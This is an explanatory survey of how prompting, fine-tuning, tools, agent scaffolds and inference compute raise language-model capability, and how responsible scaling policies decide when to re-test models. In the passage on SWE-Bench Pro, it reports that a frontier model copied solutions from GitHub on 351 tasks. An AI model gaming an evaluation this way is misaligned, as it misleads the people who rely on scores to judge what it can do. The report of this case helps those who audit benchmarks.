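Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on models from 2025 or 2026. Later measurements mostly compare whole models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, picks a reference amount of training compute and measures how much more capable later models are when trained with an amount within a factor of about 1.4 of it. This gain reflects better pretraining and data as well as post-training, and the dataset is too small to show whether the gain depends on scale.

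A 2025 article, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, makes a similar comparison among Alibaba's Qwen models and expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It reports no good data for agent benchmarks, where its author would expect post-training advances to show up more. Isolating the effect of one technique has also become harder. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models brought a jump in performance and faster improvement, but developers had increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning text within the same few months.

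### Dependence on the task and the scaling curve

The same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table, did better on factual questions than a model with about 20 times its training compute. It did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

InstructGPT's gain varied even more, depending on the measure. OpenAI made the model by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to make its answers more like the ones people preferred. The gain was over 3,900 when measured by human preference, over 130 on some standard language benchmarks, and little or nothing on many others. Davidson and colleagues consider the 3,900 too optimistic because the training optimized for human preference.

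Published results probably overstate the typical gain. Researchers tend to test a technique where they expect it to work, and they are more likely to compare the improved model with a much larger one if the comparison is favorable.

The scaling curve matters just as much, because its slope appears in the exponent. In the verifier example, suppose 200 times the compute had added 10 points instead of 20. The 8-point improvement would be just as useful for solving mathematics problems, but its compute-equivalent gain would be 200^(8/10), or about 69, because halving the slope squares the gain. A large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is very effective or that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

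Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores and used it to estimate the combined gain from fine-tuning and majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 on a benchmark of school mathematics and by 1,200,000 on a harder one. They don't believe the larger number, and conclude that a straight line fits the scores on that benchmark poorly. A direct comparison supports a more modest claim, because the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, with fine-tuning alone, did better on the harder benchmark than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had used about 67 times as much compute.

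The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which models are used to relate training compute to performance. On school mathematics, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than scaling up to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which suggests a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training compute. But the larger model was trained on too little text for its size. A large model trained on enough text would have scored higher, making chain of thought look less valuable by comparison.

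When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with results from Anthropic's models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the drop may have come from the tasks, which were less mathematical. On the eighth benchmark, the estimated gain was 0.05, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The larger model had done worse than the smaller one there, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a better score corresponded to less compute.

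The gain is also ambiguous when it varies with scale. Suppose a prompt helps only models trained with at least 10²² FLOP, and makes a 10²² model as good as an ordinary 10²³ one. By the definition above, its gain at 10²² is 10. But if gain is defined as the compute saved in reaching a given performance, the prompt saves nothing for a developer who wants only the performance of an ordinary 10²² model, because it doesn't help smaller models. The two definitions agree only if the multiplier is constant. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues avoid extrapolating and report each gain only at the scale where researchers had tested it.

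C′ may not exist for scaffolds that let a model run programs or save files, just as it may not for web access. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate of the gain for many scaffolds, including an agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. They suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead, which would measure the gain from improving a scaffold but not from adding one.

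### Forecasting the total

A safety team deciding whether to release a model's parameters needs to know what people will be able to do with the model in two years, after they have found better prompts, tools and scaffolds. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to extrapolate compute-equivalent gains for this purpose. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, and published it as context for experiments they hoped to run.

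They listed enhancements from May 2020 to October 2023 and lowered most of the published gains to guess what each would be worth on an "average task". For instance, they lowered the gain for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, from a factor of about 20 on question answering to 8, because many tasks don't involve looking things up. They then had to combine the gains, and multiplying them would be hard to justify for, say, two different ways to search the web.

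So they discounted. Within each of the five categories, they guessed how much every new technique added to the earlier ones. To combine the categories, they ranked them by total gain and gave each successive one a smaller exponent:

total = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴)

Here G₁ is the largest category's gain and M is a "composability constant". The gains multiply in full when M is 1, and only the largest counts when M is 0. The authors chose 0.6, which they call arbitrary.

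By October 2023, their category totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With M at 0.6, the formula combines these into a total of about 45,000. The total is about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8. All three values of M are within the range the authors consider defensible.

The growth rate is only slightly less sensitive than the total. The central estimate was tenfold a year, with a defensible range of about fourfold to fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously.

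Davidson and colleagues had very little evidence about how enhancements combine. On a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, they estimated that an agent method called ReAct was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 4, LATS by 400, and both together by roughly 1,850, slightly more than the product. This surprised them, because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. All three estimates come from a line through two models, where multiplying gains is the same as adding percentage points. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains can't keep multiplying for long. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that returns diminish as enhancements accumulate on the same task, though they had too little data to check.

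The forecast also could not distinguish the effect of better techniques from the effect of using more compute. Later scaffolds tended to use much more inference compute, which accounts for some of the tenfold annual growth. The forecast could not show how much an existing model can still improve, either. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any amount of scaffolding would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the total gain for a given model must have a limit on some tasks, though that limit is unknown.

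By the end of the project, they had come to think the measure itself had serious flaws, especially over long periods, and they tentatively recommend forecasting performance directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) takes that approach. Its preferred method predicts a general capability rating from a model's release date, then a benchmark score from the rating. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation (less or more effort to get the best performance out of a model) instead of estimating a compute-equivalent gain. This avoids converting gains into compute, but it loses the common unit that made the measure attractive for models of AI progress.

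### Deciding when to re-test a model

A common unit is useful in safety policies. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities can't repeat every test after every small change, so it needs a rule for when the model has improved enough to test again. It also needs a margin, because a model that narrowly passes today may fail once somebody writes a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

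*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, suggests that governments could express a buffer for post-training enhancements in equivalent pretraining compute. It argues that enhancements are unlikely to make a model as capable as one with orders of magnitude more pretraining. That may be right about general ability, but it is wrong about particular skills. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks, even though GPT-3 had used about 130 times as much compute. A regulator would therefore need a much larger buffer for a single dangerous skill than for overall capability.

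Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put a rule of this kind into practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when either of two things had happened since the last one:

- Effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in risky areas.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated.

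Anthropic's policy measured effective compute by a pretrained model's results on the relevant tasks, which makes it a compute-equivalent gain for the whole pretraining process. Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning did not count towards the fourfold increase in effective compute. They had a separate trigger based on calendar time because, according to the policy, Anthropic had no metric for their effect.

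The same document estimates post-training progress in a footnote that defines the average pace of AI progress. The definition was needed because one of the document's danger thresholds was AI that could compress two years of average progress into one. Anthropic multiplied annual growth of 4.2-fold in training compute, 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency and 3-fold from post-training enhancements, for a total of about 35-fold. It cites published research for the first two factors and calls the third an informal estimate.

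Six months of post-training progress amounts to a factor of about 1.7 at threefold a year, or about 3.2 at the tenfold a year estimated by Lifland and colleagues. On either estimate, the six-month rule would have triggered a new assessment before post-training gains alone reached the fourfold threshold.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* restates both triggers for formal testing. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, met neither, so the testing was optional, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*.

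Anthropic had already found compute-based margins difficult to apply. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page (2026), the company acknowledged that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques such as chain of thought, so they may have understated what the models could do, though the company judged this risk to be low.

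Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, a phrase the policy does not define as a multiple of compute. The threshold for accelerating AI research now refers to the rate of progress in overall capabilities. A footnote illustrates this rate with threefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, but includes no separate factor for post-training.

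## Tools and agent scaffolds

Tools and scaffolds produce most of the gains that are hardest to express in training compute. By itself, a language model can't open a file, run a program or look anything up. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is software that carries out such actions when they are specified in the model's output and returns the results as text.

### How a scaffold makes an agent

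Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised a benchmark of real software tasks. One task concerns vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent has to make vuls list the applications on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder without the ending, so "Sample.app" becomes "Sample". With a very simple scaffold, a run might go like this:

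1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task and an explanation of how to run commands on the computer that holds the code.
2. The model's reply contains a command, perhaps one that searches the code for existing Mac support.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and replies with another command. Over many rounds it reads files, writes the new code and runs tests.
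5. One test lists an application as "Sample.app". With that output in the prompt, the model corrects the code and runs the test again.
6. The model replies that it has finished. The scaffold saves the changes, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on them.

The model's parameters don't change, and the growing prompt is its only memory of the task. The loop needs little code. Mini-swe-agent, a scaffold researchers often use for comparisons, is roughly 100 lines of Python, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

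Larger scaffolds also manage the context, the text the model receives in each round. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and because the scaffold resends the prompt every round, old output adds to the cost of each later round. A scaffold can summarize early steps or save notes in a file for the model to search later.

Some scaffolds make the agent check its work. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a code library called Koota. With an ordinary scaffold, the agent passed 41 of 43 hidden tests. The modified scaffold prompted the agent, once its own tests passed, to compare them with the task's requirements. The agent found a case it hadn't tested, fixed the fault and passed all 43. That is one run on one task, but Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern across thousands of runs, in which testing after the last edit was associated with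 roughly double the odds of success. This may be partly because agents are more likely to reach a final test when the work has gone well.

A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent sends parts of a question to subagents that search for information, and another subagent handles citations. Each has its own prompt, so together they can process more text than one model could take in. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that this system did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, while using 3.75 times as many tokens. A subagent works much like any other tool in that it takes a request and returns a report. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team finds that agents cooperate efficiently in this way but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived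 peers.

### Tools that training cannot replace

A search engine supplies some facts that a larger model would have memorized, and for those it makes sense to ask how much training compute the search engine saves. The question has no answer for news from after the model's training. A better model might predict some later events, such as the favorite winning an election, but it won't predict random ones such as the result of a lottery draw.

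Davidson and colleagues' estimate of Toolformer's gain on questions about dates has the same problem, because Toolformer could use a calendar. A model without one can only guess what day of the week it is today, however long it was trained, so the gain has no upper limit.

A private database is similar. A shop could fine-tune a model on its stock records, but what the model learned would be out of date after the next sale. Any improvement would also come from access to the records, which extra compute on public text can't replace.

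Experiments are a less clear-cut case, and they matter more for AI research. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimizer trains models faster. A more capable model can guess better and may avoid some unpromising experiments. Training can therefore reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but somebody still has to run those with uncertain results. Even running the tests for vuls is a small experiment. A model could in principle work out the result by reading the code, but not if the result depends on a faulty library found only on the computer running the tests.

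Exact arithmetic is different again, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 99.9 percent of the time, and errors are independent. It will get a 10-step calculation right 99 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step calculation only 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To reach 99 percent on the long calculation, training would have to cut the error rate per step a hundredfold. More training may be able to match a calculator at any given length, but the compute needed grows with the length, so no single multiplier describes the calculator's compute-equivalent gain.

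### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers measure what a scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) this way on 642 software tasks. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks, such as compiling programs and recovering data, with nearly identical instructions in each scaffold. Lee, Nair and colleagues (*Meta-Harness*, 2026) collected scores from the public leaderboard of a similar benchmark, TerminalBench-2, where each team submits its own scaffold.

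| Model | Benchmark | Lowest-scoring scaffold | Highest-scoring scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | mini-swe-agent, 95.6% | Pi, 96.6% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi, 96.0% | OpenCode, 97.7% |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi, 84.1% | OpenCode, 91.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Terminal-Bench Pro | Goose, 48% | OpenCode and OpenHands, 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro | Goose, 38% | OpenCode and OpenHands, 46% |
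| Claude Haiku 4.5 | TerminalBench-2 leaderboard | OpenHands, 13.9% | Goose, 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TerminalBench-2 leaderboard | Claude Code, 58.0% | ForgeCode, 81.8% |

The two controlled studies found differences of at most 8 points, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. In Dan and colleagues' study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

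These percentages understate what scaffolds can do. All three scaffolds in that study were competent, and without one, none of the models could have edited a file. Two of the models also scored close to perfect with all three, which left little room for a difference. On the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode.

The differences on the leaderboard are over 20 points, probably because many teams had tuned their scaffolds to that benchmark. The comparison is also less reliable. For example, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. Without ForgeCode, the best score for Opus 4.6 was 75.3 percent, still 17 points above the lowest.

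*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the original SWE-Bench Pro, changing the scaffold around Claude Opus 4.5 moved its score by 9.5 points, while six leading models in one scaffold differed by at most 4.9 points. But the figures come from a vendor's leaderboard, and the benchmark had serious faults. An audit by Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold that made it easier to find answers online could therefore have scored higher without helping the model to program.

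Scaffolds differ more consistently in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each of the three scaffolds. Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio may be unreliable, because Goose's total comes to under 800 tokens per round, which is implausibly low for a scaffold that resends a growing prompt. One possible cause that Vats and Golev list is that scaffolds count tokens differently.

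Using more tokens doesn't reliably raise the score. Vats and Golev cite an earlier comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent with one scaffold and 57.8 percent with another, though the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

### Automatic search for better scaffolds

A scaffold is a program, so an agent that can write programs can try to improve its own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. That agent examined records of its test runs, then proposed and made a change to its own code. The system tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

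After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent with the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new scaffold could view a file by line numbers and replace a specific piece of text. It could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute.

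In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes without using any of them itself, and its early progress soon tapered off. This is good evidence that a better scaffold helped the agent find further improvements, so a small version of the feedback loop operated without any training.

The best scaffold also improved the scores of other models, raising o3-mini from 23 to 33 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 percent. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor, which suggests that the scaffold kept the newer model from using most of its ability. Gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench doubled the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

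A run took about two weeks, and successors have tried to search more effectively. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the results of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness gives a coding agent the code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold and lets it choose what to read. A search takes a few hours. With Claude Opus 4.6, it produced a scaffold that scored 76.4 percent on TerminalBench-2, compared with 74.7 percent for the better of its two hand-built starting points. However, the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. In a separate experiment on olympiad mathematics, which used new problems and models, Meta-Harness found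 a way to look up similar solved problems that raised the scores of five models by 4.7 points on average. A standard text search raised them by 3.4 points.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether gains from searching for better scaffolds carry over to unseen tasks. They ran one search method on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best scaffold and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score of three models on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the search. On the full benchmark, sampling five solutions and letting the model pick one worked better than revising the scaffold with a similar budget.

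The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent could rewrite its scaffold while it played. It built tools to compare successive screens and track routes, and Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. Each scaffold was specific to one game, so this shows that agents can adapt to an unfamiliar problem, but not that they can find a generally better scaffold.

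Xia and colleagues explain why improving an already strong agent is hard. Let p be its success rate, r the share of its failures that a new scaffold fixes, and q the share of its successes that the new scaffold breaks. Then

change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q

A new scaffold that fixes 20 percent of an agent's failures but breaks 10 percent of its successes would raise a success rate of 30 percent to 41 percent, but lower one of 80 percent to 76 percent. One method therefore intervenes only in particular situations, such as when an agent is about to finish. It raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 tested combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, though the confidence intervals for the two best results included zero.

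More capable models are generally better at improving scaffolds. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve deliberately basic scaffolds and scored the resulting scaffolds on unseen tasks. On questions about a fixed collection of documents, Claude Opus 5 closed about 60 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score, while GPT-5.6 Terra closed about 10 percent. On terminal tasks, no model closed more than 29 percent of the gap.

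### Absorption by later models

Many people in the field expect scaffold gains to be temporary. If a scaffold makes up for something a model does badly, developers can train the next model to do it well. Epoch AI makes this argument about teams of agents. Claude Research's prompts specified each subagent's role and how many subagents to start for a given type of question. Epoch AI compares these instructions to chain-of-thought prompts, which later training made unnecessary. It expects developers to use trial and error to train agents to divide up work, partly because an agent that has seen a task can better judge how much help it needs than someone who wrote the prompt in advance. This forecast is based on an analogy, though a fairly good one.

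Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, varied less between scaffolds for newer models than for older ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gathers results from many scaffolds, which range from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The smaller room for variation near 100 percent doesn't fully explain the narrower range, because the best scaffold, compared with the worst, more than doubled the odds of solving a task for each of the older models but raised them by only about a quarter for Opus. Mini-swe-agent, which has 100 lines of code, scored within a point of a far more elaborate scaffold when both used Opus 4.5.

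The searches by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also fit this pattern. Both started with very basic coding scaffolds. The 2025 search gained 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 2026 search gained nothing on unseen tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and two GPT-5.4 models. The benchmarks and search methods differed, so absorption is only one possible explanation.

Other evidence suggests that stronger models can gain more from scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds, contrary to the study's advance prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Similarly, on the TerminalBench-2 leaderboard, a hand-built scaffold called Terminus-KIRA beat Claude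 Code by 6.2 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 16.7 points with the much stronger Opus 4.6. A stronger model can apparently benefit from a better scaffold on tasks that a weaker model would fail anyway. So scaffolds may matter less on a particular benchmark as models master it, but still matter a great deal on harder tasks.

Developers can also train a model inside the scaffold it will use, which could make it depend more on that scaffold. Wang and colleagues describe Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as co-designed with their models, and *WHALE* (2026) proposes a method to optimize a scaffold and a model's parameters together. Strong dependence should give models a clear advantage in their developers' scaffolds, but Ursekar and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Xia and colleagues tested three models from Chinese developers, and all three did better in the developer's own scaffold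 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 1.1 to 5.6 points. But on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects, they did better in mini-swe-agent, by 2.4 to 9.7 points.

Training can teach a later model some of what a scaffold provides, such as when to search, when to test its work and how to brief a subagent, but the model still needs the scaffold for access to search results and private databases. When a model learns a technique in training, the gain moves from the scaffold to the model. Anyone who counts the benefit of a planning prompt in one year, and then credits the next year's model in full for planning unprompted, has counted the same gain twice.

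## Spending more compute at inference

A scaffold can stop a model after one answer or keep it working for days. The extra work uses more inference compute and often improves the result without changing the model's parameters.

Developers have four main ways to spend this compute. A reasoning model can write out more steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to use the extra text well. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program picks one attempt, for example by running tests or taking a vote. In search, a program generates several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did this with one neural network that suggested moves and another that judged positions. Finally, many agents can work on one problem in parallel and share what they find.

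### The chance of at least one success

Repeated sampling is the easiest of these to analyse. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, this comes to 5 percent for one try, 40.1 percent for 10 tries and 99.4 percent for 100.

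*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one of a model's tries is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software problems, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9 percent with one try and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one try. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved slightly more problems than one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost.

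Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one try is correct, is useful only if someone can identify the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, and tests can often do it for programs. On a set of mathematics word problems, where neither was available, Brown and colleagues raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9 percent with 100 tries to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

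Voting stops improving with more tries because it returns the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent. A vote among five tries will sometimes pick the right answer, but a vote among a thousand almost never will. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct, and that extra tries can lower it.

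Tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. The SWE-bench result also depended on tests that came with the benchmark. A programmer fixing a new bug usually has no finished test for the fix, so the same 250 tries would probably achieve less than 56 percent in ordinary work.

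### Tries that fail together

The formula also overestimates coverage when tries tend to fail together. For example, a model might have a 10 percent chance per try on half of a benchmark's problems and no chance on the rest, perhaps because it lacks some fact they depend on. Its average success rate is 5 percent. With that average, the formula predicts 99.4 percent coverage after 100 tries, but the true figure is 50 percent.

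Bay and Yearick prove that the formula, applied to an average success rate, gives an upper bound whenever success rates vary. They found almost no dependence between tries at the same problem, so the shortfall comes mainly from some problems being much harder for the model than others. The shortfall can be large even if no problem is impossible. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50 percent and the formula predicts that ten tries will all fail on 1 problem in 1,024, but the correct figure is 1 in 11.

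This makes it hard to predict what a larger budget would achieve. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the data that Brown and colleagues released. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed all 10,000 tries on 87 of 140 programming problems. Nobody can tell from this whether its chance of success per try on those problems is zero or one in a million. Smaller samples leave more doubt. With 16 tries per problem, the data fit a range of failure rates at 1,000 tries, and the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 1.5 on one dataset and more than 2,600 on another. Making more tries at each problem narrows the ambiguity, but testing more problems doesn't remove it.

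### Capability as a curve

Suppose one model always solves 40 percent of the problems on a test and never solves the others, while a second model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on each try. With one try, the first model is far better. If someone can check the answers, the two are about equal with ten tries, and the second solves nearly everything with a hundred. A model's performance depends on how much compute is used at inference, so no single number describes its capability, and the ranking of two models can change as that compute increases.

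The UK AI Security Institute measured such curves for recent models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget. When the prompt grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs the scaffold indicated whether each answer was right. The team also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

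Raising token budgets well beyond their usual levels kept improving performance in cybersecurity and on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. The best way to use tokens also varied by task. Separate parallel attempts helped most with questions a model answers from its own knowledge, and least with tasks that require it to work on files or run programs.

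Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A benchmark with a fixed small budget can therefore miss part of the progress between models. The large-budget scores are less informative in one respect, because models were told when they had succeeded and so didn't have to recognize a correct answer themselves. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath curve is also rough because it is based on only 12 problems.

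### Where returns flatten

More reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Longer sessions can also make agents perform worse. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), five models worked on tasks in four domains. As their sessions grew longer, most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, while a few got worse from the start.

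Stronger setups keep improving for much longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found gains throughout. It compares long sessions with repeated sampling using Elo, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A batch with ten times as many independent solutions as another has ten-to-one odds of containing the best solution across both, so independent sampling gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

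Up to a point, extending a session worked better than starting a new one, but after that it was more efficient to start again. One plausible reason is that a new session may avoid the early mistakes that a long one builds on.

The flattening point thus ranges from about 12,000 tokens for a small model reasoning alone to more than 100 million for an agent that can test its work. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that time limits and poor handling of long prompts can cause a plateau unrelated to the model. Observed plateaus are better evidence about a particular combination of model, scaffold and task than about inference compute in general.

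### Trading training compute for inference compute

If a smaller model with more inference compute can match a larger one, a developer can trade training compute against inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the exchange rates in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The table shows their figures as reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, converted from powers of ten to ordinary multiples.

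| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | About 10-fold | About 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |

When answers are easy to check, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute of a larger one might match it by using a million times as much inference compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord draws on this and earlier work and estimates that ten times more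 inference compute has roughly the same benefit as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.

Whether trading between training and inference compute saves money depends on how much people will use the model. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users. If the lab can maintain performance by using ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for serving, it can spend 10 units on each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20.

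An August 2026 analysis brings the comparison up to date. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and looked at how many tokens the best ones needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. By those figures, a tenfold saving in training takes about 14 times as many tokens. (The analysis itself gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its token counts.)

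Token counts make the exchange look worse than it is, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the models with ten times the training compute had about three times as many parameters, as Chinchilla scaling would suggest, 14 times as many tokens from the smaller models would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. The groups also contain models from different developers and dates, so their training compute isn't the only difference between them.

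Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. One was trained with nine times as much compute as the other, and it scored higher at every token budget. On a scientific programming benchmark, extra tokens also raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller model's, but on a benchmark of agents' tool use, the smaller model gained more from each token.

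Exchange rates also stop holding at the extremes. Scores levelled off in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although the number of tokens at which they peaked generally grew in later releases. Once the smaller model's score levels off below the larger model's, no amount of inference compute will close the gap.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

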